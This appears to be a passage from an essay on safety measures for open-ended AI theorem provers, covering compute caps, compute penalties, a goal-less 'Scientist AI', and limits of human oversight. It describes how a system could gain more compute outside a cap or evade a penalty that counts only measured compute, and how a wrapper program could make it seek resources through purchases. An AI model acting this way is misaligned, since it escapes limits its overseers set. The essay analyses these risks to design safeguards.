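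A compute cap, like the limits on time and money in Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark, can end a run whether or not the objective is finished, so it works equally well for a single hard theorem and an endless list of them.

But a cap doesn't reduce the value of more compute. A system that reaches a limit of 100 units without proving the easy theorem would still have a 63.4% chance of proving it with another 100, so if it can get those units outside the cap, it has a reason to do so. The cap therefore has to be part of the surrounding system, where the agent's own actions can't affect it, just as the rules in Lenat's EURISKO couldn't change its protected code. A low cap will also stop some proof searches that would have succeeded.

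Deducting points for compute has a similar weakness. Suppose the score falls by 0.00001 for every unit used. The hard theorem is then not worth attempting, because a unit adds only 0.000001 to the chance of a proof. But a system that earns a point for every 100 units would keep going indefinitely, because each unit earns 0.01 points. The deduction applies only to compute that the scoring program can measure, so the system would lose no points for using compute from elsewhere.

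### A system without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical safeguard, a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and doesn't act in the world. It would develop theories to explain observations and answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Such a system could estimate the probability that a conjecture is true or that a lemma would help prove it, and it would have no score to raise by acquiring computers.

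Theorem proving shows how easily people could turn such a system into an agent. Finding a long proof usually involves choosing a step, seeing the result and choosing again. A short program could ask the Scientist AI which tactic is most likely to lead to a proof, run that tactic in Lean and repeat. If the program can only run Lean tactics, it is an ordinary prover and seems harmless. But if it also asked which purchase or message would make a proof most likely, and then carried out the answer, the combined system could seek resources even though the Scientist AI has no goals.

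Choosing problems raises a similar difficulty. If people write every question, the system can't choose what to prove. If they instead ask it which conjecture would be most informative, and a program automatically works on the answer, the system is again choosing its own problems. A person could review each conjecture before the program works on it, but would have little time for each one if the system produced thousands a day.

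### Keeping open-ended search under control

Researchers who study open-ended systems have also raised safety questions. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. People value open-ended search because it produces things they did not foresee, but that unpredictability makes it hard to ensure in advance that the results will be safe. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems which keep generating new artifacts pose risks for alignment, predictability and control, and proposes ways to reduce them.

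One objection to relying on oversight here is that an open-ended process, as Hughes and colleagues define it, must keep producing artifacts that the observer finds harder to predict. A safety check that works only on predictable results would either stop the process from being open-ended or fail to recognise some of what it produces. Checking each result afterwards avoids this problem, but only if people can understand the results quickly enough.

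Formal mathematics partly avoids this problem, because a theorem does nothing by itself. Developers could let a conjecturer write any proposition but restrict its actions to sending propositions to a prover with a fixed budget, so that any surprises would be mathematical. This is practical for systems such as STP, which need only a proof assistant and compute that people control. It is harder for research agents that read papers, write programs and run experiments, because the tools that help them find new mathematics also let them affect things outside it.
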